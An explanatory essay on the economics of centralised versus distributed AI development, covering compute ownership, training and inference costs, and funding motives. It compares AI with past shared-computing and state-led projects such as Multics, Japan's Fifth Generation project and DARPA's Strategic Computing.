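# Centralised or distributed development of large AI systems: how profit, state funding and consumer demand decide

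## What can be centralised in AI, and who pays for it

Development of artificial intelligence (AI) is centralised when one or very few organisations build the most capable systems, and distributed when many independent organisations build capable systems. The AI industry of 2026 is between the two. A handful of companies make the frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time, while many more organisations build or adapt models that are weaker or more specialised. In future, one very large system under a single controller might come to do most of the work that AI does, or capable developers might multiply until no one of them matters much.

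Such a system would be very expensive, so whether anyone builds it depends partly on who has a reason to pay: investors who expect a profit, governments with a national strategy, or customers who want the product. The number of developers affects how much they rush at the expense of safety, how much power any one of them holds, and who else gets access to advanced AI, as the research organisation Forethought explains in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work.

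### Four kinds of concentration

People who argue about centralised AI may be referring to the organisations that develop models, the hardware, the number of separate systems, or control over how people use them. One of these can be highly concentrated while the others are not.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (for Google DeepMind, 1.0 to 2.5 million), and the order at the top is uncertain. Still, the figures describe a small group of developers of broadly similar size, with none close to dominating the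 field.

According to Epoch AI, whose data do not cover every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business. Several developers can therefore depend on one owner's machines, and an owner may earn more by renting to rivals than by shutting them out. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI computing probably goes to users other than the best-known laboratories.

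Where hardware is located is a separate matter from who owns it. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on groups of 8,960 chips spread over multiple data centres, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The data centres were near one another, as Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes, but the work no longer had to fit into one of them. Development, ownership and the resulting model family remained as centralised as before. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "distributed training", meaning training across many sites with one coordinator. The term can mislead here, because distributed training is compatible with centralised development. The paper reserves "decentralised training" for runs in which many parties contribute machines and no central body coordinates them, and adds that no project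 had fully achieved this by 2025.

The number of systems is harder to count, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Thousands of copies may serve different users at once, and whether they are one system or thousands is partly a matter of definition. One developer's work can also underlie many nominally separate systems. The Chinese company Alibaba has published more than 460 models under the name Qwen, Fortune (2026) reports. Other people have built their own models from these. Alibaba puts the number of derivatives above 300,000, whereas Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 151,448 in a report that Constellation Research quotes. The gap may come from the method of counting. An earlier Hugging Face survey, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, found over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base in mid-2025, but over 200,000 entries that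 carried a Qwen label.

Control over use means the power to decide who may run a model, for what purpose, and when that permission ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges the possibilities on a scale:

- At the closed end, nobody outside the company can interact with the model at all.
- Many commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, are available through an interface to which customers' software sends requests. The developer keeps the model and can refuse a request or close an account.
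- Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through such an interface, which means training it further for a particular purpose.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour) the developer has published. Others can download it, run it on their own computers and adapt it.
- A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well, and with no restrictions on use.

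A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model, even though no other organisation made it. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its model R1, anyone with suitable machines could decide how to use it, and Tencent, a much larger company, built it into its own consumer products. But open weights spread control over use less widely than download figures suggest because, as Kryś and colleagues point out, running an open-weight model for large numbers of people still takes specialised chips, usually in big data centres, at a cost beyond most organisations.

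### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

The economic case for expecting centralisation rests on the difference between training costs and inference costs. Training, the computing that makes a model, is mostly a fixed cost. The developer must pay for it before the first sale, and the bill is the same however many people later use the model. Inference, the computing that runs the model for users, is a marginal cost, the cost of supplying each further unit.

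Suppose a developer pays a fixed cost F of $1 billion for training and a marginal cost c of $20 a year to serve each user. With n users, the average cost per user in the first year is F/n + c. If two developers each train their own model and split the same users equally, the average rises to 2F/n + c.

| Users | Average cost, one developer | Average cost, two developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,020 | $2,020 |
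| 10 million | $120 | $220 |
| 100 million | $30 | $40 |
| 1 billion | $21 | $22 |

Average cost falls down each column because of economies of scale. The difference between the columns illustrates a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve at lower cost than two or more could. In this example, a second developer adds $1 billion to the total cost because it repeats the training. That is $10 per user with 100 million users, but only $1 with a billion, which a slightly better product could easily outweigh. If the training cost also rose tenfold, to $10 billion, the duplication would again cost $10 per user. How strongly costs favour a single supplier therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market, which also affects how many firms the market can support. Low costs don't guarantee low prices, because a single supplier has no rival to undercut it.

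Large AI models are generally expensive to train, but each use then costs little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. When they wrote, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text from its GPT-4o model, which they took to be close to the computing cost. Fine-tuning adds a fixed cost for each area of application, but a much lower one than the original training. Korinek and Vipra also see economies of scope, meaning that a company saves money when one product does several jobs. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in computer code, so a developer need not pay for three.

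The fixed cost of developing a model is larger than the price of the final training run, because developers run many experiments first, and this strengthens the advantage of size. Epoch AI estimated that research and experiments, rather than final training runs, took most of the computing that OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024. But inference is also a good deal more expensive than the comparison with ordinary software implies. On Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference. A company that needs as many chips to serve its customers as to develop its products has a substantial marginal cost, although *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) states that a trained model can often serve millions of users at minimal additional cost. Spending that grows with use gives the company no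 advantage of scale over a smaller rival that pays the same price for chips.

The theory identifies a pressure towards concentration, but its record as a forecast is mixed. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then well ahead. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and the revision described competition at the frontier as fierce. It still warned that the market could become concentrated later, when a model might cost more than most companies could raise.

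### Three reasons to pay

Profit is the motive for most of the spending so far, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Economies of scale give investors a reason to back the largest developer. So does the potential market, since a company that owned the only AGI could in principle sell to every part of the economy. Korinek and Vipra consider this scenario speculative but worth preparing for. The same potential market also attracts competitors. Korinek and Vipra compare this to digital platforms in the early 2000s, when many companies entered, lost money for years in the hope of being the one to survive, and eventually left the market to one or a few. If AI follows that course, the profit motive will first increase the number of developers and then reduce it.

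Profit can also lead a company to give up control over how its models are used. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for free, and Korinek and Vipra offer two commercial explanations. The first is that Meta's main income came from advertising, which a free model did not undercut. The second is that Meta had started late and its model was too weak to sell against the leaders. Neither explanation requires a commitment to openness, and a company in that position might well stop giving its models away once it had one worth charging for.

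State funding backed by a national strategy does not necessarily centralise AI development, though it may seem the force most likely to. A government can pool money, chips and researchers in one project without needing a profit, and it may want to if it sees AGI as a national security matter. But Forethought observes that a government can also be heavily involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships, which leave several developers in place, and that competition law normally works against monopolies. The risks of a single project may also discourage a government from pursuing one.

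Many governments want sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that the state owns or controls, so that no foreign supplier can cut it off. Their spending on chips reflects this. According to Korinek and Vipra, the United States set aside more than $50 billion for its semiconductor industry in 2022 and the European Union €43 billion in 2023, while China's latest state-backed fund as of 2024 came to $47.5 billion. A single world supplier might have been cheaper, but each government paid for capacity at home because it did not want to rely on the others. Such spending can concentrate developers and hardware inside a country while spreading both across the world.

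Buyers' demand is the least discussed of the three drivers, although commercial developers must eventually satisfy it. It favours concentration when customers settle on one general-purpose assistant and stay there. Korinek and Vipra think that this inertia makes a leading position much more stable. They also think that network effects, which helped digital platforms dominate by making a service more valuable with each new user, are much weaker for AI models, since a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend joins. Demand favours distribution when customers want something that a distant supplier cannot easily give them. A hospital may be unwilling to send patient records to another company's servers. A manufacturer may want a model that it can adapt and that will not disappear when the supplier changes its prices. Such customers have a reason to choose open-weight models and run them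 on their own machines.

That choice spreads control over use, but it does not necessarily spread development. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers chose for their studies. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Qwen accounted for 49.9% of the open-weight choices, and Chinese models together for 60.5%. Researchers are unusual customers, and many pay nothing for the model, so businesses may choose differently. But downloads are similarly concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, more than twice the total for eight other leading open-model developers combined. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular of the roughly two million models on its site accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

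## Large shared computers against personal computers, 1950s to 1980s

Between the 1950s and the early 1970s, many specialists expected computing to centralise because one large installation seemed to do the work more cheaply than several small ones. People now expect AI to centralise for much the same reason. The specialists thought a few big centres would hold the hardware, and with it much of the control over its use, and that everyone else would connect by telephone line. Customers later bought millions of small computers of their own instead.

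### Grosch's law

Herbert Grosch, an American computer specialist, turned the cost argument into a rule in 1953. He wrote that a machine had to be a hundred times as fast to do a calculation at a tenth of the price. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reproduces the passage. Grosch's law is more commonly stated as a computer's power rising with the square of its cost.

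The cost of a computer is C = kS^a, where S is its power and k is a constant. When a is 1, twice the power costs twice as much, so size brings no advantage. When a is below 1, there are economies of scale. Grosch's law sets a at ½, so twice the money buys four times the power.

Suppose two departments have $1 million each, enough for each to buy one unit of computing power. If they pool their money, the $2 million buys four units, or two for each department. If they need only one unit each, they can share a two-unit machine for about $1.41 million and save about $590,000. The advantage grows with the number of departments. Ten of them could share a ten-unit machine for about $3.2 million, while ten separate one-unit machines would cost $10 million.

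The evidence behind Grosch's law was thin. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, a later column in Computerwoche, Grosch recalled first plotting it on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950. His points included desk calculators, punched-card machines and a few early electronic computers whose costs he could only guess. He thought the line fitted for decades partly because manufacturers used it to set their prices. If he was right, buyers who centralised because of the law were responding to manufacturers' pricing policy as well as to the real cost of building computers.

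Kenneth Knight's comparison of computers introduced between 1944 and 1967 gave Grosch's law its best support. His data fitted the law up to about 1963 but not afterwards. Even the earlier fit depends on his use of a single model for all years. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (The Shape of Code, 2016) found that individual years, fitted separately, do not come close to the law. It also points out that Knight combined some 30 characteristics of each machine into one measure of performance and did not explain where his cost figures came from. The source of those figures matters because manufacturers often rented computers to customers and could vary what they charged.

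### The computer utility and Multics

Time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly between users so that each seems to have it to themselves, made sharing a large machine much more attractive. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in a 1961 lecture that if such machines caught on, "computing may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. The Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill developed the idea in *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). According to the website History of Information, Parkhill foresaw customers drawing as much computing as they needed, online, from a seemingly infinite supply. He compared the service to electricity and considered public, private, government and community forms of it.

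IBM, the largest computer manufacturer, came to expect time-sharing to make up 30% of the market, according to James Pelkey's online History of Computer Communications. General Electric predicted that 75% of all computers would support it by 1970, and *Business Week* forecast that the time-sharing business would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years. Regulators took an interest because a computer utility with strong economies of scale might be a natural monopoly, and in 1966 the Federal Communications Commission, which supervises American telephone companies, opened an inquiry. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) asked whether the new industry should be left alone, licensed or regulated. In *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, Selwyn (1970) tested whether the economies of scale existed, since the case for regulation partly depended on them.

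Multics, which began in 1964–65, was the most ambitious attempt to build a prototype of the kind of information utility that Greenberger (1964) had described in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article in *The Atlantic*. Three organisations took part, and the *Multics timeline 1965-2014*, a history from a website that former developers contribute to, lists their aims. MIT's Project MAC wanted to advance the design of operating systems and build the utility. Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted a good tool for its own researchers. General Electric, which supplied the hardware, wanted profit and a leading place in the industry, where it had less than 4% of the market to IBM's 60% or more.

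The US government paid for MIT's share through ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. According to the timeline, ARPA contributed about $3–4 million a year in the early years, most of which went to Multics. According to a 1994 MIT page, ARPA contributed less, $2 million a year for eight years, and the two companies contributed comparable resources.

The builders of Multics compared the service they wanted to the electric power and telephone companies. It would run continuously, serve users at remote terminals, and grow without forcing anyone to reorganise their work. It had to serve large and small customers equally efficiently, and to store files reliably enough that people would trust it with their only copy. Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen set out nine such goals in *Multics* and claimed substantial progress on all of them.

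Progress on Multics was slow. General Electric delivered the computer in January 1967, more than a year late, and the software ran far more slowly than its designers had expected. In 1968 ARPA wanted to stop funding the project. Edward Fredkin joined the review committee on the understanding that it would recommend closure, but he later recalled changing his mind and steering it towards recommending that the work continue. Bell Laboratories left in April 1969 because it was still paying rent on a machine that its staff could not properly use. Some of its researchers went on to write Unix, a much simpler operating system. In a 1971 magazine column, Grosch, whose law was the best argument for big shared machines, placed Multics at the impossible end of the range of feasibility.

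MIT opened Multics to paying users in October 1969, and by mid-1971 revenue exceeded running costs. Corbató and colleagues reported about 500 registered subscribers, of whom about 55 could do fairly demanding work at the same time. Most trivial requests took between one and five seconds. The system crashed once or twice a day at MIT, where developers were still changing it, and each crash interrupted every user.

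Honeywell, which bought General Electric's computer business in 1970, sold Multics commercially from 1973. A two-processor system cost about $7 million. About 25 installations were running by the end of the decade, at customers such as the US Air Force, General Motors and Ford, and sales in France raised the total in the 1980s. Honeywell cancelled development in 1985, although Multics was then the only profitable product in its division. The last site, a Canadian defence installation, closed in October 2000. Most customers bought their own machine and shared it among their staff, so Multics succeeded as a shared computer within large organisations but did not become a public utility.

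### The turn to personal computers

Smaller machines had begun to compete before Multics opened. Minicomputers, such as the PDP-8 that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965 for about $18,000, were cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department. During the 1970s even a few groups within Project MAC acquired their own. Intel began selling microprocessors, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip, in 1971. These brought the price of a computer within reach of individuals. A chip is expensive to design but cheap to copy, so a manufacturer that sold millions could charge very little for each. Economies of scale now came from making many identical processors more than from building bigger computers.

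Falling prices alone would not have ended sharing if Grosch's law had continued to hold. When all computers become ten times cheaper, the large ones keep their proportional advantage, but the saving in dollars shrinks. The next table shows this saving, assuming that Grosch's law holds exactly and that each user needs as much power as one separate machine provides.

| Users sharing | Saving per user if a separate machine costs $1 million | Saving per user if a separate machine costs $3,000 |
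|---|---|---|
| 2 | $293,000 | $879 |
| 10 | $684,000 | $2,051 |
| 100 | $900,000 | $2,700 |

Sharing a computer saves each user at most the price of a separate machine. That saving is a strong reason to put up with a queue when a machine costs $1 million, but at $3,000 a business might well give it up to let an employee have their own computer.

People wanted personal computers for several reasons. On Multics, a system administrator registered users and set their quotas, and project administrators could decide which programs their members could run, while the owner of a personal computer needed nobody's permission. A personal computer also responded at the same speed whether or not colleagues were busy, and its failures affected only one person.

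Software gave businesses a practical reason to buy personal computers. VisiCalc, which Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released for the Apple II in 1979, was the first widely used electronic spreadsheet. A manager could change one figure and immediately see every dependent total change, without asking the computer department to write a program. Many people bought an Apple II to run VisiCalc. IBM's Personal Computer followed in 1981 at a starting price of $1,565. Companies that already bought from IBM found it reassuring, and independent firms soon offered a large choice of programs for it.

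VisiCalc also helps to separate the effect of cost from that of demand. Frankston wrote much of it on MIT's Multics system, working at night when computer time was cheaper, so a shared computer was powerful enough for the task. But it could not offer that power at any hour, at a steady speed and under the user's control. The move to personal computers required cheap chips, because nobody would have paid $1 million per manager for those advantages. Cheap chips made separate machines affordable, but people chose them because they wanted this convenience and control. It is hard to say how much cost and demand each contributed, since the price fell and the software appeared in the same few years.

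Buyers of personal computers gave up some advantages of shared systems. Multics, for example, had shared files, and its access controls were strong enough to win a US government security rating that no other system then held. Hardware and control over its use spread to millions of desks, but some forms of concentration remained, as most personal computers came to rely on Microsoft's operating system and Intel's processors.

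### Testing the law in the 1980s

Researchers meanwhile checked whether Grosch's law still held, that is, whether larger computers still gave more power for the money. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, sorted computers into groups by size and power, and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. The law therefore gave a company that had already settled on a mainframe a reason to buy a big one, but no reason to choose a mainframe over several minicomputers, and centralisation depended on that choice. A follow-up, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the relation between cost and power differed between classes of computer, and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers.

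Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, examined prices and performance and rejected the law altogether. He concluded that computing had constant returns to scale (a = 1 in the formula). His references include trade-press surveys of 98 systems in 1981 and 212 systems in 1985. An economist objected in *ACM forum* (1988) that Mendelson had started from a "true model" with constant returns and then presented those returns as a finding.

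Simulating a market with constant returns is a legitimate way to check whether a statistical method can make economies of scale appear where there are none. This can easily happen when an analyst fits cost against a measure of power that contains random errors, because the errors flatten the line and make the estimate of *a* too low. The problem is worse within narrow groups of similar machines, where the real differences in power are smaller but the errors are the same size. This may explain part of Ein-Dor's result. But such a simulation cannot show that returns in the real market were constant, so if Mendelson's conclusion rested on the simulation alone, the economist was right.

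The study *Computer hardware performance* similarly found no economies of scale for mainframes and large minicomputers between 1981 and 1985, using two standard microeconomic methods and both purchase and lease prices. According to The Shape of Code, the public data for the years after Knight are too sparse for a reliable answer. Still, most of these results suggest that Grosch's law did not hold by the mid-1980s. With constant returns to scale, the same computing power would cost as much from small computers as from large ones, so buyers would choose according to their other preferences.

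### The return of sharing

Computing later moved back towards shared machines. In 2005 the American writer Nicholas Carr argued that large data centres would supply computing to companies over the internet. Ten years later, he recalled on his blog Rough Type that many big computer companies and their customers had thought the idea laughable. *Utility Computing Tears Down the Water Wheel* (HPCwire, 2007) reports that he compared the change to factories giving up their own water wheels for electricity from the grid. Carr estimated that private computing infrastructure made up half of most companies' spending on equipment, so they could save a lot by sharing. Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006, and "cloud computing" became the usual name for such services.

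These savings come from buying in bulk, from spreading fixed costs over many systems, as The Shape of Code notes, and from letting different customers use the same hardware at different times, which was the original idea of time-sharing. Grosch's law does not explain them, because cloud data centres consist of thousands of fairly ordinary machines. Users kept their personal computers and used the shared ones as well. Faster networks removed much of the inconvenience of working on a distant computer. Bell Laboratories' programmers had worked on Multics over telephone lines that carried only about 10 to 15 characters a second, whereas a broadband connection can make a distant computer feel almost as responsive as one on the desk.

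The utility's advocates were roughly right about where computing would end up, but they were about forty years early, and an investor who had backed them in 1966 would probably have lost the money. They wrongly assumed that the relation between size and cost in one generation of machines would hold for later ones.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

New chips or better training methods might change the relation between investment and results in AI in the same way. But the case for centralised development is stronger in AI than it was in computing, because an AI model's quality depends partly on how much its developer spent on training. A spreadsheet gave the same total on an Apple II as on a mainframe, so the buyer of a small computer lost speed and capacity but still got the right answer. A customer who chooses a cheaper AI model may get worse answers, or find that it cannot do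 the task at all, and independence from a large supplier is then worth less.

It does less to strengthen the case for centralised use. A mainframe's computing power stayed in the machine room, but people can run an open-weight model on their own machines even if only one organisation could afford to train it. The cost of running AI in a data centre or on a device would then influence where people used it, but would not determine how many organisations could build it.

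The personal computer also won because many office tasks stopped needing more power. Once a cheap machine could recalculate a budget instantly, a faster one added little. Some uses of AI, such as transcribing meetings or sorting routine letters, probably have a similar ceiling. The precedent is a good guide to these uses but a poor one to research, or to competitive work such as finding flaws in a rival's software, where a slightly better model may be worth much more and customers have a reason to keep paying for the models backed by the most investment.

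## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American reply, 1982 to 1993

In 1982, the Japanese government began a programme to build computers for artificial intelligence. The US Defense Department followed in 1983 with a larger programme. Both governments paid for machines that few customers had asked for, because officials believed that intelligent computers would soon matter to national prestige, industry or defence.

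Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had used earlier national projects to help Japanese computer makers catch up with foreign ones, and by 1979 they largely had. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers. He wrote that officials were considering a different role for such projects, in which Japan would develop leading technologies as a contribution to world science and accept the risk of failure. They called the planned machine the fifth generation because it was to follow four generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips.

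A committee held well over a hundred meetings before it settled the plan for the Fifth Generation project in 1981. MITI and the computer manufacturers then set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which ran the project and set the technical direction for all the organisations involved. The companies lent researchers to ICOT, usually for about three years, and MITI paid the research budget. The total over eleven years was about 54 billion yen, or $417 million at the conversion used in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). According to *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994), ICOT had 90 researchers of its own in the 1991 financial year, and another 500 people worked on the project at subcontracted companies.

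### Japan's bet on logic programming

ICOT chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose a program contains the facts that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the computer tries the rule against the facts until it finds Aiko, and each step it takes is a logical inference. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, and it aimed to build a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second.

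Logic programming suited programs that reason from stored knowledge, which many researchers then regarded as the route to AI. It also seemed to suit parallel computers, in which many processors work at the same time, because different processors could follow different rules. The British computer scientist David Warren recalls in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, saw logic programming as the link between such programs and parallel computers.

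ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, but Prolog could not run several processes at once. The researchers so designed a new language, KL1, in which a process that has chosen one rule cannot go back and try another. This made the processors easier to coordinate, but programmers had to write some of the searching that Prolog did automatically.

By 1992 ICOT had five designs of parallel inference machine, with about 1,000 processors in total, and an operating system to run them. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims that this was the world's most powerful equipment for processing symbols, and that some programs ran dozens to hundreds of times as fast as on one processor. One of these programs proved mathematical theorems and later settled some open problems in algebra. Another predicted the possible judgments in a criminal case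 from its facts. Biologists used a third to compare protein sequences. The project thus met much of its technical specification, although nothing it built came close to general human reasoning.

Few people outside the project could use the results, because the main software ran only on ICOT's own machines. A high-level committee that MITI appointed rated the work highly as research but concluded that it was too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. ICOT began giving the software away in August 1992, and MITI paid for two more years of work, at about 1.3 billion yen a year, to make it run on ordinary computers. By the end of 1994, more than 2,100 people had downloaded it.

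Outside opinion was divided. A *New York Times* report of June 1992, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close" without the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The foreign scientists who assessed the project for ICOT that year were more favourable, and Warren credited it with a major scientific impact. But according to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, ICOT expected to hear from researchers who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

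Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, defend the project by arguing that MITI meant it mainly as basic research for the benefit of the international community, and never as a way to make Japanese industry more competitive. Furukawa's account of MITI's early discussions supports them. But if the project was basic research, its organisation is harder to defend. Warren thought MITI had used a framework better suited to industrial development, fixing the duration, phases, milestones and hardware in advance, and that nobody can plan ten years of basic research so tightly.

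### How ordinary computers caught up

A special-purpose computer is worth building if it does its job much faster than a general-purpose one, and if that advantage lasts long enough to repay the cost of design. According to Furukawa, the number of circuits on a chip was quadrupling every three years. If the speed of general-purpose computers grew at the same rate, they would be 4^(10/3), or about 100, times as fast after ten years. A special-purpose computer that started out 20 times as fast would lose its lead after about six and a half years, unless its makers redesigned it to use newer chips.

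ICOT redesigned its machines, and its single-processor machines kept up with that rate of improvement. It fell behind on parallel machines, the project's main focus. Each processor in the final parallel machines was only about two and a half times as fast as those in their predecessor. Meanwhile, companies such as Sun, Intel and Digital Equipment Corporation were competing to sell ordinary processors in large numbers to businesses and scientists, so customers with no interest in AI paid for each improvement.

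A rough comparison of ICOT's own figures suggests that an ordinary workstation could make more inferences per second than a board in ICOT's parallel machines. Furukawa forecast that in 2000 one circuit board would make about 20 million inferences per second, a hundred times as many as a board in those machines, which implies that theirs made about 200,000. Once Uchida's group had adapted KL1 to ordinary workstations, it ran at 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a Digital one. The comparison favours the workstations because they did not have to coordinate with other processors. Still, 27 of the Digital machines would have reached the lower end of ICOT's target if they could have divided the work perfectly, whereas the 1981 plan had allowed for a thousand processors.

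In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Rick Stevens (1992) likewise concluded that special-purpose hardware gave knowledge-based programs no performance advantage. Stevens worked at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and had used ICOT's machines there. He recommended that publicly funded researchers write software for general-purpose machines and leave hardware to industry. He also warned that government-supported consortia may be unable to "read the market", especially over long periods.

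ICOT had some flexibility. It planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, and it replaced Prolog when the language proved unsuitable. But it kept to its original choice of logic programming on purpose-built parallel machines. Abandoning either part would have meant admitting that the project had lost its purpose, and a single institute with a ten-year mandate had little incentive to do so. A company that made the same mistake would probably have run out of customers sooner, while its competitors tried something else.

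### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the American programme. Under its earlier name, ARPA, it had paid for much of Multics. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the standard history of the programme. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, and Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records. According to DARPA's accounts, the programme cost almost exactly $1 billion over the decade, on top of the agency's normal spending on computer research. That was more than twice the cost of the Japanese project.

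Members of Congress saw Strategic Computing as the answer to Japan. DARPA's own aim was machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason, and it planned to develop the necessary chips, computer designs and AI software together. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to strengthen this technology and find out what uses it made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought that neither Congress nor the armed services would pay without a promise of specific products. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA selected three applications that seemed likely to become feasible and would also interest the services. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history, matches each one to a service:

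- The Autonomous Land Vehicle was for the Army. It was supposed to drive itself across open country, but its vision software could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture of the surroundings, and DARPA cancelled it. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) nevertheless calls it the next major advance in outdoor robotics after the experiments of earlier decades.
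- The Pilot's Associate was for the Air Force. It was meant to assist a fighter pilot in the cockpit. The contractors delivered some useful components before DARPA cancelled it.
- Battle Management was for the Navy and came closest to its goal. It produced two working expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, which the Navy used for planning and analysis.

Roland and Shiman attribute the programme's failure to the way its parts depended on one another. The vehicle needed vision software, which needed faster computers, which needed new chips, and researchers had to invent all of these within the same few years. They count at least eight schemes for managing the programme, none of which lasted long. Kahn, Cooper and the main author of the plan all left in 1985, and budget cuts followed in 1986 and 1987. By the end of the decade DARPA could see that the programme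 would not achieve machine intelligence. It quietly moved the effort to high-performance computing (very fast machines for scientific calculation) but kept the old budget heading, and Congress never asked for an accounting.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme did not fail in the same way as the Japanese project, because its researchers could use the commercial progress that ICOT had to compete against. DARPA spread its money across many universities and companies, and it could drop an approach that was not working. It bought its researchers specialised machines for LISP, the usual American language for AI, just as the field was turning to ordinary workstations, but it soon corrected the mistake. One of Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving research vehicles used a commercial laptop on the road, which had been developed independently of the programme.

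In 1982 a group of American companies responded to the Japanese project by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) to share the cost of long-term research. It settled in Austin, Texas. Competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, and a company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 reduced this risk. It required courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition, and it limited damages to the actual loss if the partners had notified the government in advance. Companies could then share the fixed cost of early research and still compete with separate products. MCC lasted until about 2000 but did not give its members a decisive lead in AI.

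The project also led several other governments to fund AI research at home, though Japan had presented it as a contribution to world science. Warren traces Britain's Alvey programme to the perceived threat from Japan. Treleaven writes in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the project's main effect abroad was to change how other governments organised research.

### People, parallel computers and chips

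The project's most valuable result in Japan was probably the people it trained. ICOT employed only about a hundred researchers at a time, but they rotated, and many more people worked for its subcontractors. The *Evaluation Report*, one of the foreign assessments, puts the number who benefited in the hundreds, while the *New York Times* puts it at perhaps thousands. Uchida reports that about 30 moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. Without the project, Japanese companies might have trained many of the same people for more marketable work.

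Strategic Computing also left useful technology behind. DARPA supported the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors, and helped bring such machines into practical use. They were hard to program, however, and their maker, Thinking Machines, went out of the hardware business. MOSIS, a DARPA-funded service that predated the programme, manufactured chips designed by university researchers so that they could test their ideas without a factory. Work on speech recognition and written language processing met or exceeded its goals. A planning program called DART helped the US military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but they give no calculation.

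Both governments were right that parallel computing would be important to AI, and modern models run on thousands of chips at once. But those chips mostly do arithmetic for neural networks, not logical inference, and many descend from graphics processors that people first bought to play video games. Consumers thus paid for much of the early development of the hardware AI eventually needed.

### Central direction at the frontier

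In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) offers a general explanation for records like Japan's. He argues that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technology, while decentralised systems are better at the frontier, where nobody knows which approach will work. When a country is catching up, planners can judge their own factories against what others have achieved. At the frontier they have no such benchmark, and the knowledge they need is scattered among many people. Frey's examples include the Soviet Union, which grew fast by copying established industry but ran its computing centre at Zelenograd from Moscow and fell behind. He notes that Japan had directed about two-thirds of its research at better processes, which helped much more in cars and televisions than in software.

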